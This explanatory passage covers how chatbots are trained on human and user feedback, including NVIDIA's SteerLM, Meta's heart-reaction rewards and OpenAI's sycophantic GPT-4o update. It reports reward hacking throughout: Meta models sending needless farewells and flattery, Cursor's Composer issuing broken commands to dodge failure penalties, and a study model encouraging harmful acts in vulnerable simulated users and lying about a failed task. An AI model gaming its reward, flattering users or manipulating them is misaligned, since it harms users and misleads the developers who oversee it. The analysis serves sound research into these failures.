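The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06, which should make a model less likely to pad its answers. But the replies also came from newer models and were three times as long, so the drop may not be entirely due to a change in the annotators' attitude to length.

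The better labels greatly improved reward models. With the same 70-billion-parameter base, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better of two replies 88.8% of the time on a standard test, against 66.1% for one trained on the original HelpSteer. By then, NVIDIA was using the ratings both as tags and as ordinary rewards. For PPO, it combined them into one number: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

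The team also admitted a weakness in SteerLM, which trains a model on tagged replies but never checks that its output matches the requested tags. SteerLM 2.0 adds that check. The model writes ten replies to each prompt, and training moves it towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule, using the reward model to estimate how likely each reply is to deserve the tags. All the methods in this table except plain fine-tuning used the same reward model or the ratings used to train it.

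| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench, but the team had used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. On the other three tests, it scored below the model with no feedback training, though the differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are within or close to the margin of error. So tagging has no clear advantage over DPO or PPO when the labels are equally good.

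### Upvotes as preference data

HelpSteer's ratings were expensive, but Reddit users have rated millions of comments for free. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. The raw score would make a poor tag, because 50 points may be the best score of the week in a small forum and unremarkable in a large one. Early comments also collect more votes because more people see them.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset deals with both problems by turning votes into comparisons. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subject areas, including cooking and legal advice, and both comments in a pair answer the same post, so they had roughly the same audience. To correct for timing, the researchers kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. As Stevens (2023), in *Predicting Helpful Responses*, explains, such a comment won more support despite being less visible.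 If a comment from 9 a.m. has 200 points and one from noon has 150, the gap may only reflect the extra three hours, and the pair is left out. If the noon comment has the 200 points, the pair goes in. (One rule on the dataset's Hugging Face page states the timing condition backwards, but the overview, which DagsHub reproduces, has it right.)

The correction discards every case in which the first answer was also the best. Later writers can read the earlier answers and improve on them, so a reward model trained on these pairs might learn to favour features of late comments, such as replies to what others have said, which make no sense in a chatbot's answer. The correction also does not change who votes or why. Readers of a legal advice forum may not know the law, and they may upvote a comment because it is funny or takes the poster's side. A larger successor, Hugging Face's *SHP-2*, adds votes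 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

### Source labels in pretraining

Since 2025 several teams have returned to CTRL's source labels, mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced MeCo, which puts each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Standard training averaged 55.7% with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. The team trained each model only once, and MeCo did worse on three of the ten tests, including one of social reasoning.

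Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well (56.7%), so the model benefits from knowing which documents belong together rather than from what the name means. Meaningful names can still be used to steer the model. On a test of common sense, putting a trivia site's address before the question raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Starting from Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic. Invented addresses can also steer the model. Leaving out addresses for the last 10% of training is essential, because a model that had always seen them averaged only 50.3% without them.

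A later study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), reports that only web addresses sped up training. Quality scores and broad topic and format labels brought no clear benefit, although the topic and format labels were useful for steering the model. Gao, Wettig and colleagues had done almost as well with topics as with addresses, but their topics were specific, such as "technology leader biography". More detailed metadata also worked better in *Beyond URLs* (2025), where full addresses helped more than domains alone and models trained with finer labels represented a document's topic more clearly.

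Tags can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained a model on strings of symbols generated from 32 artificial grammars, and labelled half the examples with the grammar used. They then gave the model the start of a string, without a label, and had it complete the rest. The table shows how often the completed string was grammatical.

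| Tags in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Partial (3 of 5 rule choices) | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Full (all 5) | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The model had not learned to work out the grammar from a few symbols because it could rely on the tags. A chatbot trained with mood tags could have the same trouble judging mood from a short message such as "fine" if nobody supplies a tag. SteerLM avoids this by always supplying tags.

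Another weakness is that a tag is only text, and later text can outweigh it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the model a separate input for tags, which the conversation cannot alter. It replaces a few human ratings with 844 tags. Each tag has a description in words and stands for a group of features found in the text through another model's internal activity. When an attacker added text designed to suppress a concept the model was being steered towards, the model kept 92% of its score for expressing that concept, compared with 73% for a model of similar size with SteerLM-style tags in its prompt. The result was similar for smaller models trained on the same data. The method did slightly worse on general benchmarks, and labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the training.

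### Reward hacking and faulty labels

Tagging avoids the worst reward hacking because the model learns from a fixed set of texts. Through trial and error, Ziegler and colleagues' policy learned to produce "These These These", which a classifier scored highly. A model trained on tagged text can't learn this because nobody wrote that string, so it isn't in the training texts.

Bayes' rule also limits how much asking for a tag can raise a reply's probability. If 1% of replies have the tag, asking for it makes any given reply at most 100 times as likely. In the earlier example, empty compliments grew from 0.1% of the starting model's output to 58% because a reward model overrated them. Suppose a labeller instead gives the same "happy" tag to those compliments and to the 10% of replies that are genuinely cheerful. Asking for "happy" then produces compliments only about 1% of the time.

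This protection disappears if the labels have a finer scale and the developer asks for the maximum. If good cheerful replies get 7 and the compliments get 9, a model asked for 9 should write nothing but compliments. SteerLM set quality to 9. HelpSteer also set verbosity and complexity to their maximum of 4, but HelpSteer2 found that 2 gave better answers. Someone who adjusts tags until a test score peaks is optimising against that test, though more slowly than PPO would. SteerLM 2.0 trains on the model's own replies with a reward model's scores, so the model can again learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

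Tagging also doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to its starting point. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the fine-tuned model and produced very improbable text, while the model trained with DPO stayed close. SteerLM has no KL penalty, and it learns from replies that people and other models wrote. The paper's version differed from NVIDIA's in several ways, so NVIDIA's models may have drifted less.

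Tags reproduce any faults in the labels. If annotators rate flattering replies as helpful, a request for maximum helpfulness is partly a request for flattery. Separate labels help only if annotators can tell the qualities apart, and in HelpSteer2 the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94. Verbosity is easier to separate from helpfulness, so a developer can ask for an answer that is both helpful and short. All of HelpSteer's annotators lived in the United States, and Wang and colleagues warn that the ratings probably reflect what Americans find helpful. Tags for the annotators' countries could record differences between countries, but only if the developer had recruited annotators in more than one.

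## Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions, 2024–2026

Most chatbot users never rate the replies they get. The MIT team of 2019 had too few votes to train a good bot, but Meta has so many users that even rare reactions add up to a large dataset. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these reactions to train Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to write replies that people would mark with a heart. They argue that paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, so a model trained on annotators' choices may not suit everyday users. Another team at Meta, which builds chatbots that play characters, tried the same kind of signal and decided against training on it directly.

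### Why Meta chose hearts

Users react to a reply in Meta AI by pressing and holding it and picking an emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to collect, clearly positive or negative, and linked to whether people kept using the product. They tested the link with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor. The outcome was whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

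Users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to stay. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, after adjusting for how many messages users had sent and how many images they had requested. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs up and 7% lower for thumbs down. If 20% of users stay, the odds are 0.25, and raising them by 8% gives 0.27, which means 21.3% of users stay.

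This compares different people, and those who give hearts may already have liked the chatbot. Ten percentage points is also a huge difference for this signal, because users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies.

### From hearts to a reward

A random sample of a million replies would contain about 1,000 hearts, and a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. The team therefore built a dataset of a million examples in which 10% of the replies had hearts, and trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on it. This reward model takes up to ten turns of conversation, plus the user's latest message and the reply, and outputs the probability p that the reply will get a heart. The loss is −log p for a reply with a heart and −log(1 − p) for one without. If p is 0.3, the loss is 1.20 with a heart and 0.36 without.

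Hearts are a hundred times as common in the training data as in real use, so the model's probabilities are far too high. A reply that it scores at 10% should get a heart only about 0.1% of the time. This does little harm, because training depends mostly on the ranking of the replies, which stays the same.

On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart above one without in 85% of pairs. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less. But nobody had trained those ten versions to get hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score remains reliable once a chatbot is trained to increase it.

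The 85% figure has a further weakness, because the two replies come from different conversations. If someone writes "thank you so much, good night", almost any friendly answer has a good chance of getting a heart. A model can therefore do well by recognising messages like this, without learning much about which reply is better. The team did test whether a reward model can learn to rank replies from single ratings. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad. Accuracy on the comparisons fell by only 3% against normal training. In that test, however, every prompt was equally likely to keep its good reply or its bad one, so the prompt did not help the model predict the label, whereas it helps a lot with hearts.

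The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It wrote four replies to each prompt, and about 10,000 steps of training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The team also used helpfulness and safety rewards based on annotators' comparisons, weighted at 0.7 and 0.3. They trained three versions, with the heart reward weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own prompts, and those for the heart reward were ordinary user messages.

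### What the live test found

Meta assigned users at random to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
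| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for the 28% gain and about 1% to 19% for the 9.7% gain. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person sends many prompts and some people give hearts freely. If this raised the variance by even a fifth, only the larger gain would still be statistically significant.

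Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a Bradley–Terry score mean little because only the differences between scores matter. A gap of 0.25 points implies that annotators would prefer the version with the highest heart weight to the one trained without hearts about 44% of the time. For the middle version, the figure is about 48%. The loss is therefore moderate, at least in annotators' judgement.

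The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", and tended to end the conversation. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye, and it did so again each time they wrote.

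### Where the farewells came from

Users often give a heart as a closing gesture. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. A good conversation led to both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two go together. A policy can therefore increase its reward by writing farewells, even when the user hasn't reached the end of a satisfying conversation.

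Farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. Per million replies, the version trained with the highest weight on hearts got 280 more hearts than the version trained without them, and about 20,800 more of its replies contained "bye". If a farewell raises the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, those farewells account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone.

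The increase may also have occurred because Meta's test measured hearts per message instead of hearts per user. If 1,000 conversations of ten replies each receive ten hearts in total, the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot ends those conversations after eight replies and still receives ten hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%.

People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse, so the reward model gave valid refusals low scores. The team tried using a small safety classifier to remove the examples that caused this, but it barely helped. One likely reason is that removing examples doesn't add any in which a refusal gets a heart. The team then went back to nearly unfiltered data and relied on the separate safety reward to protect refusals. Judging by the table, this mostly worked, though safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

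The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how they built 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Llama 3.1. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight after it. For each version, the team collected conversations with the previous one, updated the reward models, retrained the chatbot and tested it on users for a week.

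The team's goal was engagement, which it measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week, such as days, in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is total activity per person, counting only people who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on the version they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. If people had used the characters three days a week, an 8.8% gain would raise that to about 3.3 days.

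Depth can rise when people stop using the chatbot, because it counts only those who still use it. If five people send two messages each and five send ten, the average is six. If a new version drives the first five away, the average rises to ten but breadth falls, so the two measures are more informative together. Some of the gains came from new features. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting the model decide to send them contributed to a further gain of 2.1%.

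Nie and colleagues trained small models to predict five kinds of behaviour, including hearts, thumbs up, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They concluded that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

A clarifying question helps only later, when it leads to a better answer. Users then put their thumbs up on the answer and not on the question, so a reward model learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. This may help explain why the heart-trained versions of Meta AI asked fewer of these questions.

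Another is the ending bias that led to the farewells. People tend to react as they leave a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so pleasantries and flattery get higher rewards. Nie and colleagues link this to the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The balance of positive and negative reactions also varies with the subject. As an invented example, suppose 90% of reactions in romantic role-play are positive, but only 50% of reactions to generated images are. A reward model can then predict reactions fairly well by identifying the subject, without judging the reply.

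The last bias is that a reaction can reflect an earlier part of the conversation. A user who has been happy for ten messages will probably react well to the eleventh, so the reward model learns to score the user's earlier mood instead of the latest reply.

Some of these biases do more damage than others. GRPO, which Nie and colleagues used for most of the later training, compares several replies to the same prompt. If the reward model adds a bonus for a popular subject or a happy user, every reply in the group gets the same bonus, so it cancels out. The remaining differences in reward may be mostly noise, though, and GRPO in its usual form magnifies them. The preferences for long answers and for pleasantries don't cancel out, because replies in the same group can differ in length and pleasantries.

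### What went wrong in version 12

Before releasing a version, the team measured how often reward models preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from the public but only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's own testers. When the public used it, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

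Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation. The policy had learned to score well with the reward model on the kind of conversation the reward model was trained on, but the improvement didn't carry over to other conversations or to real behaviour. The proportion of replies with emojis had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and it fell again after the team changed its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data. But version 11 had one of the best results, with depth up by 18.2%, so emojis alone can't explain the failure.

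From then on, the team aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement improved again. The threshold is only a rough guide because it rests on one failure, and it would probably differ for another reward model. The gap between the two sets of prompts is better evidence of a problem, since real improvements should appear in both. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise recommends basing the decision to stop training on evidence of quality that the training doesn't use.

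Partly because of this failure, the team kept reaction models out of direct reinforcement learning and relied mainly on a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. It now used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up only to help rank candidate replies for the supervised training data, and it stopped using predictions of hearts.

This approach relies again on annotators, whom Han and colleagues had wanted to move away from, and their judgements are also hard to predict. The annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, often while chatting with the character themselves. The final reward model predicted these live choices correctly 65% of the time. Earlier versions managed only 50% to 55%, where 50% is chance, on choices collected after their own training, so the team had to keep collecting new comparisons.

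### Lower weights and firm limits

Han and colleagues mainly dealt with reward hacking by trying several heart weights and choosing one that did little damage. They saw no obvious hacking at 0.1, but the figures are less reassuring. Lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 avoided almost three-quarters of the loss in helpfulness, but it also lost about two-thirds of the gain in hearts and left more than 60% of the additional farewells. Follow-up questions fell by about half at either weight. A lower weight makes the model learn less of everything in the heart reward, so it can't remove the goodbyes without also reducing the warmth.

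They suggest a constraint on helpfulness as a better approach, though they have not tested it. In an example with invented figures and scales, a proper answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for hearts, while a needless goodbye scores 0.5 and 4. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, the answer totals 1.2 and the goodbye 1.55. If hearts count only for replies that score at least 1 for helpfulness, the goodbye's total falls to 0.35. When the user has just said good night, a farewell is helpful, so its hearts still count. *Optimizing the Score* agrees that a firm limit can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty on drift. But this limit depends on the quality of the helpfulness reward, and if annotators mistake flattery for help, hearts will count for flattering replies too.

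A limit can also apply to the hack itself. *IR³* (2026) describes a method that splits the reward into a clean part and a part that comes from hacking, then subtracts the second part multiplied by a penalty λ. The penalty increases when hacking rises above a chosen ceiling and decreases once hacking is under control. Meta could have set a ceiling on unnecessary farewells and let the penalty adjust. However, somebody has to identify the hack first, and subtle flattery is harder to count than farewells.

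### Cleaning the comparisons

Nie and colleagues discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to choose by those superficial features. They also tracked phrases and formatting in the chosen and rejected replies, and looked for sudden changes after each stage of training.

In one experiment, Meta's team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The prompts included earlier messages full of emojis, and the policy copied their style. The team concluded that it had to clean the prompts as well as the reward.

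*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives another reason to be sceptical of filtering. Adding less than 1% of biased data to a clean set of comparisons gave a reward model a strong preference for a format, which policies then exploited. A filter therefore has to catch nearly all the biased data, but strict filtering discards much of the training data and produces a weaker model.

An alternative is to add examples that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite rejected replies to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list. They then trained reward models to prefer the original chosen reply to the rewritten one. They tested the models on 100 pairs of replies for each fault, with three people judging each pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases before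 this training and 32.5% after it. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already chose flattering replies less often than people did, and the new examples made them choose such replies even less often.

That last result shows a problem with using human choices as the standard, because a reward model that penalizes flattery more than people do counts as miscalibrated even though a developer might prefer it. Meta could use the same method to discourage needless farewells by adding an unnecessary "bye" to rejected replies. It would have to exclude conversations that really were ending, or the chatbot would stop saying goodbye altogether.

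*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that policies trained with a small language model as the judge learned to write very long replies, repeat what the other speaker had said, ask needless questions and offer several alternative lines in brackets. Better filtering and a reward based on length stopped some of the simpler tricks, but others replaced them. All of these tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge that was not used in training, which suggests that better reward models would help.

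*AutoRule* (2025) extracts explicit rules for good replies from a language model's reasoning and rewards the policy for following them. The policy's win rate stayed high when it was trained with these rules or with a different method of controlling for length. It began to fall after step 52 when the policy was trained with an ordinary reward or one with a simple length penalty. Each measurement used only 128 examples, so small differences between the methods mean little. Developers can read the rules and notice a bad one, which they can't do with heart reactions.

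### Choosing examples instead of rewarding directly

In the method Nie and colleagues chose, the chatbot writes several replies to a real prompt, the reward models score them, and the best one enters the training data if its score passes a threshold. Choosing the best of four replies moves a policy by at most about 0.6 nats, compared with the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, so one round of selection can't exploit a faulty reward very much.

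But Han and colleagues also chose the best of four replies, and their model produced the farewells. They repeated the selection over thousands of steps, each time starting from a policy that earlier selections had changed. Doing little selection with a weak signal protects against this, but a team that selects again for every new version can slowly lose that protection. Meta therefore needs to keep monitoring phrases and win rates.

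The software company Cursor took the opposite approach and trains its coding model, Composer, directly on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The training discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking too many clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Meta's reward had instead made questions too rare.

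Cursor's engineers noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. They also began to count broken commands as failures. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but the share of edits kept is hard to fake, because programmers keep code that works for them and usually find out soon if it doesn't.

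*Learning through Discernment* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from experiments with a small model that learns while in use. It recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions and adding verified outcomes where they exist. It also points out that actions are not distorted by politeness, since a customer who gives up may thank the chatbot but doesn't buy anything. A heart from a user who is leaving may also be a polite gesture.

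Other researchers look for more information in what people write. *WildReward* (2026) uses a language model to grade a reply based on the user's next message. The reply gets the top grade only if the user explicitly expresses satisfaction. This provides a signal for far more than 0.1% of replies. But when the user's message is neutral, such as "Okay, next question", the model may grade the reply on its content instead, so the reward no longer comes from the user.

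In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and collect written reasons. They found that 20% to 30% of the correct choices made by several leading reward models rested on faulty criticism of the replies. Rewarding a model for making the same main points as a human critic improved both its reasons and its choices. Rewarding it only for the share of the human's points it covered tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a long list of complaints covers more of them, so the team used a score that also penalises irrelevant points. Written reasons take much more work than tapping a heart, but they could show whether a user liked the answer or was saying good night.

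### Does engagement measure what is good for users?

Meta's case for engagement starts from the lack of a better way to judge whether a chatbot is good company, since conversations don't have correct answers to check against as mathematical problems do. Nie and colleagues argue that live tests at least give developers a measurable target, and they cite the millions of people who use services such as Character.ai and Replika as evidence of demand. They say Meta's characters are meant for entertainment, social connection and well-being.

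Some of the improvements were plainly good for users. Wrongful refusals in public conversations fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. People may well have spent more time with the characters because the characters worked better.

But the measures don't separate this from less welcome reasons for staying. Nie and colleagues tracked refusals, tone, formatting and general ability, but not whether people felt better, slept less or saw their friends. A week is also too short to find out. Meta has an interest in how long people spend on its platforms. According to Nover's *Meta wants AI users — but maybe not like this*, the company said in December 2024 that it expected AI characters to exist on its platforms alongside people. In the controversy that followed, PC Gamer's *Meta wants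 AI characters to fill up Facebook and Instagram* treated the company's own early characters as another form of engagement farming. It quoted one of them as saying that its real purpose was to collect data and target advertising. A chatbot's account of its makers' motives is weak evidence, because it can make one up to suit the question.

Hearts are less closely tied to users' wellbeing than their link to retention suggests. Even if that link were entirely causal and 20% of new users stayed, an increase from 0.100% to 0.128% in the share of replies that receive a heart would raise retention to only about 20.003%. The live test provides good evidence that people tapped more hearts but almost no evidence that they were better off.

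A/B tests can also mislead when people change what they ask for. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two models that write emails for 100 users each. Both write a usable routine email 90% of the time, but the second writes with more tact, and 70% of its difficult emails are usable, compared with 30% for the first. Users who get an excellent routine email come back with a difficult one. In the second round, the first model receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and the second receives 10 routine and 80 difficult. Their success rates are 83.3% and 72.2%, so the better model looks worse. A model can also raise its score by steering people towards easier requests. A chatbot trained on heart reactions could do this by moving from practical questions to affectionate small talk. Li recommends reporting what users asked for as well as how well the model did on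 each kind of request.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Some of these users were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds. In a later version, only 2% of the users responded this way, and their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference from the original model.

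The obvious safeguards helped less than the team expected. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a setting where the chatbot tried to book tickets and failed, this filtering stopped it from lying about the failure, but it learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

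All of these users were simulated, and the experiment assumes that some real people would reward a chatbot for bad advice. Williams and colleagues think only a minority plausibly would, but their result with 2% shows that a minority may be enough. A chatbot that remembers past conversations would have plenty of clues about who these people are. Meta's heart reactions rose most in companionship and relationship support, where dependent users are likely to be found. An average over a million prompts would not show how the chatbot treated them.

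Meta's two signals also reward different replies. If a lonely user writes at midnight that they should go to bed, a reward for hearts favours a loving goodbye, while a reward for continuing the conversation favours another question. The goodbye is better for a user who needs sleep, and the question may be better for one in distress, but neither reward depends on which kind of user is writing.

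## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and why approval rewards flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal much like the hearts Meta used. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem.

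### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT learns from several rewards at once. Some measure whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe or consistent with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Others measure whether users like the reply. The relative weight of each reward shapes how the finished model behaves.

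The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One was the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably added to the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

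Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward contributed, because the company's two accounts don't report how heavily each reward counted or what happened when the model was trained without one of the changes. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and doesn't mention a combination of causes. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a routine part of training, so what was new in April may have been how OpenAI used it.

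Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

### How a second reward can tip the balance

An invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. The developer adds the two rewards, giving thumbs a weight of w:

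total = main + w × thumbs

The candid reply totals 1.0 + 0.2w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.9w. The flattering reply scores higher when 0.7w exceeds 0.3, or when w is above about 0.43. At that point, the thumbs reward has only 30% of the combined weight.

With a KL penalty, the model's behaviour changes gradually around this threshold. Suppose the starting model writes the flattering reply 20% of the time and the candid one 80% of the time, and β is 0.1. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

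| Thumbs weight w | Candid total | Flattering total | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 9% |
| 0.43 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 77% |

Without the thumbs reward, training almost eliminates flattery. When the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.3, the candid reply still has the higher total reward, but flattery is more than seven times as common. The thumbs reward can therefore bring back flattery without outweighing the main reward. This fits OpenAI's account that its primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check.

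The example also shows how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail it together. Adding the thumbs reward at a weight of 0.3 leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.09. Suppose another change cuts the candid reply's lead on the main reward from 0.3 to 0.2. If the developer makes only that change, the candid reply still wins. If the developer makes both, the flattering reply wins, because its advantage of 0.21 from the thumbs reward exceeds the candid reply's lead of 0.2.

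### Why the tests favoured release

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, has experienced staff talk to it, and tries it on a small number of users in an A/B test. The April model did well on the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

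The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how people used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs up. ChatGPT's users had therefore both trained and tested the model, a practice Ziegler and colleagues warned against, so any preference for flattery in their ratings would have raised the model's score. A short test also ends before most people can find out whether the advice they liked was good.

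### The rollback and GPT-4o's retirement

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and let volunteers try some models early. It admitted it had not announced the update properly, because it had expected the effect to be subtle. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

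The restored GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed it. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some had told OpenAI they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI (2026) credits their feedback with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though developers could still use it in their own software. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of its remaining ChatGPT users began building replacements.

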